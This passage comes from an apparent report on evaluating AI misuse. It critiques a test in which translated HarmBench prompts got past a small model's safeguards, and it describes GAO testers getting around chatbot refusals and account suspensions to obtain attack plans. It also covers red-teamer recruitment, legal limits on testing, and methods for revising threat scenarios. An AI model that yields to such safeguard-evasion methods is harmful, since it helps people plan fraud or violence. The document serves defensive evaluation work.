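A test that works for the people it covers can also mislead when it is used on others. Gaikwad gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Gaikwad tested whether something similar happens with AI safety tests by sending 75 harmful prompts from HarmBench to the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In English, none of the 75 drew an unsafe answer. The same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe answers in 375 trials (9.3%), five to eight in each language. Two thirds of the unsafe answers came from the 25 prompts that included some background text.

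The difference is striking, but the test has several weaknesses:

- **The statistics.** Gaikwad reports that a gap this large would arise by chance only 0.13% of the time if the true rates were equal. That calculation treats the 375 trials as independent, although they are the same 75 prompts five times over. A prompt that gets past the safeguards in Hindi may well do so in Bengali too.
- **The translation.** A program translated the prompts, and no native speaker wrote or checked them. A clumsy translation could slip past a safeguard that would have caught a fluent one, or it could turn a harmful request into a harmless one.
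- **The judge.** A small AI model decided which answers were unsafe. No Yoruba speaker confirmed the seven unsafe answers in Yoruba, for example.
- **The missing prompts.** The test began with 100 prompts. Gaikwad dropped the 25 on copyright after finding that the model would reproduce song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. This is a sensible reason, but it also removed a category in which English did badly.

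The statistical problem is the easiest to fix. We can compare each language with English, looking only at prompts that failed in one of the two languages. All five such prompts in Tagalog failed in Tagalog. If the two languages were equally risky, that would happen one time in 32. For the eight in Swahili or Bengali, it would happen one time in 256. So the gap is probably not due to chance, but a statistical test can't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes in Yoruba than in English.

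Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, which is a fair description of a result from one small model. The paper also cites an automated method that found up to 195% more failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English messages. That comparison changes both language and length, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The test used a translation of an existing list and added no new harms, so it doesn't show that people are needed to find them. The whole process took about two hours on a laptop, and a developer that already has a set of fraud tests could do the same right away. Identifying frauds that are common in a country but have no English equivalent to translate would take someone who knows that country.

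### Covert tests by a government auditor

Outsiders can also find problems just by choosing different scenarios. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested the four most used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the agency chose a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electrical grid as its scenarios, with experts' help, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each.

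All four gave information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each within 12 hours. Their safeguards responded, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the testers got around them. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews. The companies generally said they would keep improving their products' safety.

Neither scenario involved the biological and chemical weapons that developers' frameworks emphasise, so the results support the earlier complaint that companies have defined catastrophe too narrowly. The tests didn't measure uplift, and they can't be used to rank the four companies because each chatbot faced only one scenario. They show what outside testers can contribute, but both scenarios were severe attacks, so they provide no evidence about fraud, harassment or sexual deepfakes.

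### Whether a tester's background matters

Little is known about who does red-teaming, partly because companies keep much of the work confidential (*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people involved in or close to red-teaming in China, including engineers, product managers, university researchers and outsourced testers. Only one was an outside subject-matter expert, in risk and crisis management. The sample is too small to represent the country's industry, but it fits the impression that most red-teamers know more about AI than about crime.

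The best evidence on testers' backgrounds comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers. They had 225 people try to make a chatbot break safety rules, in 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns. Some testers had to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the group made about half of these attacks, and non-members made the rest. Other people then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule.

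Background affected the judgements. Members of the targeted group said that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for non-members. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. But background made no clear difference to the attacks. Group members got the chatbot to break the rule they had been given 26% of the time, and non-members 29%.

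Gaikwad cites the study as evidence that evaluators catch the failures their background prepares them to expect. The study supports this for people who judge a model's answers, but not for people who attack the model. It also gave every tester a rule to break, so it measured how well they found violations of listed rules and couldn't show who would have found harms missing from the list. All the participants lived in the United States, and all the conversations were in English.

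Giving testers more freedom doesn't necessarily widen the search. Weidinger and colleagues compared the conversations from their own exercise with those from two exercises that had more open instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Anthropic's testers concentrated on requests for help with malicious acts, while those at DEF CON often tried to extract passwords and personal data. The exercises also used different people and models, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

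None of the three matched the problems users had in ordinary use. Of 3,165 real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory, about 30% concerned advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the red-teaming conversations. Most of those users were probably not trying to misuse anything, but the mismatch suggests that testers asked to imagine problems will imagine a fairly narrow set. It may be better to ask them which problems they have seen.

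### Recruiting people who know everyday harms

Developers often recruit red-teamers for their skill at breaking safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new defence. Applicants described their experience of jailbreaking, and an AI model scored their answers for effort, skill and ethics. This is a good way to find people who can search thoroughly, but it might give a low score to a woman who has spent ten years helping victims of domestic abuse, even though she would recognise the letters to the school at once.

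For everyday harms, an evaluator could recruit from at least four groups. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not findings.

| Recruits | What they know | What they might add |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigators and bank fraud staff | How money moves, and where frauds usually fail | Fake "recovery services" that defraud the same victims again |
| Abuse-support workers | How people use ordinary tools to control a partner | Complaints to an employer, landlord or school |
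| Content moderators | How abuse changes to get past the rules | Group harassment in which each message seems acceptable |
| Speakers of under-tested languages | Local slang, institutions and ways of paying | Scams that imitate a local lender or charity |

The recruits' first task should be to describe cases, before they see the developer's list or the model:

1. Ask each recruit for ten recent cases, without names or details that could identify a victim.
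2. Compare the cases with the list, and set aside those that don't fit anywhere.
3. Turn these into requests and conversations, with the recruit checking that they are realistic.
4. Try them on the model, with an experienced red-teamer helping if it refuses.
5. Give the new scenarios to automated tools, which can search for variations in wording and language.

Suppose 12 recruits describe 120 cases. The list already covers 85 of them, 25 are familiar harms in a form that no test includes, and 10 are new harms. The evaluator should report both of the last two counts, because an attack success rate would not show that the recruits had added anything. Many of the cases may not have involved AI, but they still show that the harm exists. The fourth step tests whether the model would help with it.

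People who help victims see only the victims who ask for help. Former offenders could fill part of that gap, as they did for Anderson and for the researchers who interviewed workers from romance-scam compounds. Former offenders know which tasks take the most time and would therefore benefit most from AI.

The case for recruiting such specialists is plausible but largely untested. None of the studies described here compares how many new harms fraud investigators find with how many ordinary red-teamers or a language model find. A developer could run that comparison cheaply by giving each group the same number of hours and asking independent judges which suggested harms are new and realistic.

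### Pay, distress and legal risk

How testers are paid affects what they look for. Prizes for successful attacks encourage people to repeat the easiest ones, and a fraud investigator who spends a day explaining an unfamiliar scam might earn nothing. Weidinger and colleagues paid for time, at or above the local living wage, so that testers had no reason to rush. Companies are also moving the work to outside vendors, often overseas, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). A developer that hires speakers of Swahili or Tagalog through a vendor should check how much the vendor pays them.

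The work can also be distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators, whose repeated exposure to disturbing material can damage their mental health. Red-teamers face added strain because they play a role and help create the material. Someone testing for harassment may spend hours writing as an abuser. This could be especially hard for abuse-support workers, some of whom may have been victims themselves.

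Weidinger and colleagues built in rest breaks and let people opt out of tasks. Such protections matter even for a general pool of testers, since about a third of the participants in that study reported anxiety. A developer recruiting people to look for everyday harms should also let them choose their subjects in advance, offer counselling, and pay them in full if they stop. Automation reduces people's exposure to disturbing material but doesn't end it, because they still have to check the results. Feffer and colleagues used an AI attacker to write their prompts, but reviewing the answers still exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

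Outside testers face legal risks too. A company's terms of service usually forbid the requests that a red-teamer needs to send, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes that companies can enforce those terms by closing accounts or taking legal action. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, got no reply, and left those models out. Anyone who recruits outside testers should first get the developer's written permission for them.

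### Sexual imagery of children

Making or possessing sexual images of children is a serious crime in many countries, whatever the purpose, and a developer's permission to run tests does not change that. A tester who asks an image generator for such an image may commit that crime if the safeguards fail. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns of legal and ethical limits on what testers can generate.

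Britain has legislated for an exception, called the "technology testing defence". The Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) proposed it that November in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter about government amendments. The defence covers testing for child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, so it could also help people who test for sexual deepfakes of adults. According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers. The foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

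The bill has since become law, as the law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* reports, but parts of a British act can take effect after the act becomes law. In August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked a related offence, on AI tools for generating child abuse images, as "prospective". Before relying on the defence, testers should therefore confirm that it is in force and that they have authorisation.

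American testers have less protection. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing, but that these exemptions don't protect testers from stricter federal laws. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher quoted in the article, wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption so companies can test their models without fear of prosecution.

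Without such an exemption, a developer can still take legal advice on narrower checks, such as whether a filter blocks written requests while the image generator is switched off. That tests only one safeguard and does not show what the generator would produce if a request got through. Even experienced volunteers should not test this without legal authorisation.

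## Revising threat scenarios as new misuse appears

A list of harms goes out of date even if fraud investigators and abuse-support workers helped write it. Offenders change their methods, and new models make different methods possible. Evaluators therefore need a routine for turning new cases into tests and for dropping tests that no longer provide useful information.

### From a reported case to a test

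Suppose a fraudster copies a young man's voice from an online video. He uses the copy to telephone the man's grandmother, says the police have arrested him, and gets her to send $4,000 for bail. Her bank finds out. The case could become a test in seven steps:

1. The bank reports the case to an evaluator, with its evidence that the voice was synthetic.
2. The evaluator classifies the case by harm, method, language and type of victim, using the same headings as in an audit of existing tests.
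3. She compares it with her list of threat scenarios. It may be a known harm done in a known way, a known harm done in a new way, or a new harm.
4. If the harm or the method is new, she writes a threat scenario for it.
5. She turns the scenario into test items and adds innocent counterparts, such as an author who wants an audiobook in his own voice.
6. She runs the items on current models and sends the results to someone who can change the safeguards.
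7. On a fixed date, she decides whether to keep, rewrite or retire each item.

If her list includes impersonation fraud but every scenario uses written messages, the bank's case is a known harm carried out in a new way. One well-documented case is enough to justify adding a scenario, but she might wait for a second, unrelated case before writing dozens of variations.

Confidentiality can stop the process at the first step. The bank owes its customer privacy, the police may need to keep evidence confidential for a trial, and an AI company may not want to reveal how it spotted an offender. Test items are also hard to share. One benchmark builder argued in an interview with Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because models will soon be trained on it. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. An evaluator can publish the scenario and keep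 the exact wording private, but then outsiders can't check the test items.

Often nobody has the job of keeping the tests up to date. Only one of the five benchmark builders in that study regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the cost and the lack of reward. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone used it. Li and colleagues also say that the field has no agreed rules for revising or retiring a benchmark, and nothing like the notices that warn programmers when software is obsolete. Interviewees from industry said that companies constantly adapt their own tests, but companies rarely share these tests.

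Under OpenAI's framework for the most severe harms, an internal group of company leaders reviews and approves the threat models for the tracked categories, and the company revisits the categories periodically or when it learns something significant. The framework doesn't cover fraud. Someone at OpenAI may well maintain the fraud tests, but outsiders can't learn from the framework who does so or how often they revise them.

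Changing a benchmark also makes its scores harder to compare. Suppose version 1 of a fraud benchmark has 100 items and model A refuses 90 of them. The maintainer retires 20 items that every model refuses and adds 20 from recent cases. Model B refuses 78 of the 100 items in version 2, so it looks 12 points worse than model A. But on the 80 items that appear in both versions, A refused 70 and B refused 72. B refused only 6 of the 20 new items, and nobody has yet run those on A. The maintainer should report scores on the shared items separately and run the new items on older models while those models are still available.

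A perfect score is a weak reason to retire an item, since models may have learned its wording without learning to recognise the fraud. The evaluator should first reword the item and test it again. If the models still refuse, she can move it to a set she runs once a year. The harm should stay on the list, because a scam that has fallen out of use can come back.

### Judging whether offenders will use a system

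A realistic scenario can still be unlikely. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out a way to judge how likely people are to misuse a particular AI system for a particular purpose. The assessment has three stages, which give the framework its name: plausibility, performance and observed use.

Before the first stage, someone has to choose which misuses to assess. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts, studying past incidents, reading existing lists of risks, following what worries policymakers, and looking for weak points in high-risk systems. The bank's case would come in as a past incident. The stages would then look like this:

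| Stage | Question | Possible evidence on voice-clone fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | A tester copies a consenting volunteer's voice and has the copy read out a plea for bail money |
| Performance | How well does it do it, compared with other methods? | Relatives try to tell the copy from the real voice, and the evaluator records the cost and time per call |
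| Observed use | Do people do it in practice? | Records from voice-cloning companies, banks and police; journalists' investigations; incident databases |

At the plausibility stage, one success is enough to show plausibility. A near miss may count too, because offenders can improve a system with better prompts or extra tools, and Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin to allow for this. A failure is harder to interpret, since the tester may not have found the right prompt. For most everyday misuse, though, evaluators learn little from this stage. Almost any chatbot can write the script for the call, for example, and tools made for copying voices already exist.

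The performance stage tests whether the system is better than what the offender already has. A fraudster can phone an old woman and pretend to be her grandson without AI. Suppose that one in 100 grandmothers pays when he disguises his own voice, and three in 100 pay when he uses a copy of the grandson's. A plain call takes five minutes, but finding a recording of the right grandson takes another 20. In an hour he can make 12 plain calls and expect 0.12 payments, or 2.4 calls with a copied voice and expect 0.07, so the copied voice is less profitable per hour even though it is three times as persuasive.

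If an AI agent finds the voice recordings a scammer needs, he can make 12 calls an hour with copied voices and expect 0.36 payments, three times as many as with ordinary calls. A test of voice quality alone would miss this change, so the evaluator should test the whole job, including the search for recordings.

Researchers can't ethically measure these payment rates by running the scam on real grandmothers. Goldstein and Sastry suggest working with companies to add AI-written messages to phishing training the companies had already planned. A bank could similarly use cloned voices of consenting managers in its staff training. Bank staff are probably harder to fool than a frightened relative, so the results would be more useful for comparing two systems than for predicting losses.

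At the observed-use stage, investigators find out who uses the system, for what, and how often. The answers can overturn the original scenario. Goldstein and Sastry imagine testers who worry that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a new chemical, when the terrorists actually use it to plan the timing and location of an attack. They also give an example from the 1980s, when American analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

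Threat scenarios for voice cloning could also need revising. Investigators might find few scam calls asking for bail money and many attempts to get past a bank's voice check, which would need a different test because the cloned voice has to fool software instead of a person.

Goldstein and Sastry note that no third party has verified whether AI companies would catch particular misuses. Their framework can reduce uncertainty only about misuses that someone has already thought of, and it estimates likelihood more directly than harm.

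Although the stages are presented in order, real work goes back and forth between them, since observed misuse can lead to new red-teaming. For fraud, it often makes more sense to start with observed use, because there are so many real cases. Evaluators have to rely on plausibility and performance for an engineered pandemic.

### Looking for new harms on Reddit

Incident databases depend mostly on journalists, who may hear about a new harm late or never. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms in what people write on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. Most of the team worked at Google. They used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, for nearly all the sorting:

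1. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They left out comments because they could see only some of them.
2. The model picked out about 575,000 posts that described a harm or worry connected with AI.
3. It labelled each post by who used the AI, whom it affected and how serious the writer thought the harm was, and then wrote a short summary.
4. It extracted 1.6 million short descriptions of problems from the summaries and merged them into about 43,000.
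5. It organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
6. It assigned every post to one or more of these.

The researchers gave the model no existing list of AI harms when it built the categories. They then compared the result with the 24 subdomains of the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of risks published by researchers. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of these and partly covered eight. It omitted the concentration of power, environmental damage, and the welfare of AI systems. It included cyberattacks but not the development of weapons.

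Rowe and colleagues highlight several harms that the MIT list lacks, including unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, workplaces that adopt AI too early, and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. Most of these don't require a user who intends harm, so they add little to a list of misuses. Fraud and deepfakes were already on the MIT list. The post counts do at least show how often Reddit users raise them:

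| Subcategory | Posts | Share of all harm posts |
|---|---|---|
| Minor annoyances | 99,458 | 17.3% |
| Fraud, scams and impersonation | 16,076 | 2.8% |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media abuse | 14,929 | 2.6% |
| Predatory lending and debt-collection harassment | 8,495 | 1.5% |
| AI-assisted malware and cyberattacks | 2,930 | 0.5% |
| Political disinformation | 2,087 | 0.4% |

The row on debt collection is probably the most useful for an evaluator. It concerns lending apps that use automated messages, tracking and public shaming to pressure borrowers. Rowe and colleagues don't discuss it in detail, and some of these apps may use only a bulk-messaging program. But the row suggests a scenario that a list built around scams and insults could easily omit, in which a lender asks a chatbot for 500 different messages to borrowers' relatives and employers. An evaluator could read a sample of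 the posts to see whether anything like this has happened.

The counts include fears as well as experiences, and several people may have posted about the same event, so the counts don't measure the number of cases. The deepfake posts include complaints from people who struggle with pornography addiction as well as from women whose pictures someone had altered.

The filter also made many mistakes. The researchers checked 50 of the posts it had accepted, and only 35 concerned harm from AI. At that rate, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong in the collection. Rowe and colleagues report that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts, but they calculated this from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. In the full collection, the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 rejected posts was relevant, as in the sample, the filter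 missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80%. One error is too few for a precise estimate, but 97% is probably too high.

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are also younger, better educated and more likely to be male and American than the general population. They did not systematically test the model in languages other than English. The grandmother who lost $4,000 and an Indonesian victim of a romance scam are both unlikely to appear in the data. Leaving out the comments may also have removed useful evidence, because other victims might say there that the same thing happened to them.

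Rowe and colleagues believe the method could reveal new harms within days. Their best evidence is that posts about grief rose sharply when OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025 and when it retired the model in February 2026. However, they analysed the posts afterwards, and OpenAI's decisions were public. They have not yet shown that the method can find a new scam before fraud investigators do.

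Testing this would be cheap, since the study's computing cost about $3,500 in total. An organisation could run the method every month, publish a dated list of the new misuses it found, and check a year later which had appeared in police reports or incident databases and how long that took.

### Estimating what is still missing

An evaluator who has collected cases from banks, databases and Reddit will still want to know how many kinds of misuse she has missed. She can get a rough idea from a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's:

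chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total cases

Suppose an evaluator has 200 misuse cases, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate is 30 ÷ 200, so about 15% of the next cases should be of a type she hasn't seen.

This works because we can treat a case picked at random from the 200 as if it had just arrived. It would look new if no other case shared its type, which is true of 30 of the 200.

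The estimate's margin of error also depends on how many types appear exactly twice. If 12 do, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 8% to 22%. With so much still to find, collecting more cases would be worthwhile. If she reached 400 cases and only 12 were the sole example of their type, the estimate would fall to 3%, and she might do better to look for a different source.

The answer depends on how finely she divides the cases. Hardly any type will appear only once if she puts every scam under "fraud", but nearly all might if she treats a fake arrest and a fake car accident as different types. She should decide on the types before counting, at a level of detail where a new type would need a new test. The formula also doesn't estimate how many types are missing or how much harm they do.

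A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a random sample, and incident records are far from random because they favour new crimes. Suppose the 200 cases cover 50 types, made up of the 30 that appear once and 20 that appear repeatedly. If the press reported the first case of every type but only one in ten of the later ones, the 150 repeats on record represent about 1,500 real ones. Adding the 50 first cases gives at least 1,550 real cases, so the true chance that the next one is of a new type is at most about 2%, far below 15%.

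The formula can also give too low an estimate. If victims never report certain kinds of misuse, and those kinds make up 30% of the total, at least 30% of real cases will be of types missing from her list, but the formula could still give 15%. The mix of cases also changes over time, especially when a new tool comes out, so an estimate from last year's cases may be a poor guide to this year's.

The formula is more reliable for a random sample, such as the sample suggested earlier of 200 accounts banned for fraud. The result would apply only to fraud that the developer catches, but it would show whether 200 accounts were enough to learn from.

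### What has prompted revisions so far

Several organisations revised their lists of threats in 2025 and 2026, for different reasons. When the British government gave the AI Security Institute its present name in February 2025, it also announced a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks rather than bias or freedom of speech. Ministers chose these priorities, so politics clearly played a part, but the crimes were real and the change brought government testers closer to everyday misuse.

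OpenAI moved in the opposite direction two months later. In the earlier version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it had promised a continual search for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk and made persuasion one of the four categories it tracked. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories, saying it didn't meet the criteria introduced in the updated policy. The company also argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling AI content.

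OpenAI gave no incident or test result as a reason for the change. It also removed nuclear and radiological threats from the tracked categories, but kept them as a "research category" and promised to develop better threat models and tests for them. It didn't make persuasion a research category, although it said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. OpenAI therefore seems to have removed persuasion because of its new definition of severe harm more than because of any evidence that AI persuasion had become less dangerous.

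Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, while others praised the framework's clearer categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, also opposed the removal. More broadly, it complains that OpenAI's approach to AI autonomy is to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". The same complaint applies to new kinds of misuse. If a company adds a category only when it can describe the route to harm and measure it, it will tend to add categories late. OpenAI could reply that it can't build a useful test for a danger nobody can describe.

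In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Within five months, two leading companies had made opposite decisions about closely related dangers. They differed over what belongs in a framework for severe harm. A change in capabilities can't fully explain the opposite decisions, because both companies knew roughly what AI could do by then.

OpenAI later returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on Californian and European rules published on May 28, 2026. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Legal requirements are the most likely reason OpenAI included it, since the EU code lists the same danger. An evaluator who wants companies to test for a neglected harm may therefore be more effective persuading regulators to name it than collecting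 more cases.

Incidents and new capabilities did prompt OpenAI's next revision. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's hacking skills had made its work on safeguards more urgent. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. But both concerned cybersecurity, which OpenAI already tracked. Anthropic also revised its policy in 2026, but its misuse thresholds still covered only chemical and biological weapons.

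The stated reason for these revisions was never a scam or a sexual deepfake of an adult, though there were plenty of cases. In early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images from photographs of real women. Some of the posts that Rowe and colleagues collected describe very similar misuse, though the researchers don't name the tool. One woman wrote that men were using the tool to alter her old pictures and post the results under her messages.

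There appears to be no public account of a developer adding a test because of the Grok cases. The closest example is the revision of Anthropic's surveillance tests mentioned earlier. The British legal defence for people who test image generators isn't an example, because the government proposed it before the cases became widely known, and it permits tests without requiring them.

Developers may have privately added tests for new scams, which they could learn about from user logs and feedback. OpenAI publishes a log of changes to its framework. Developers could publish a similar log for their fraud and harassment tests, with the date each test was added and the kind of case that prompted it, without identifying victims or revealing the test's wording.
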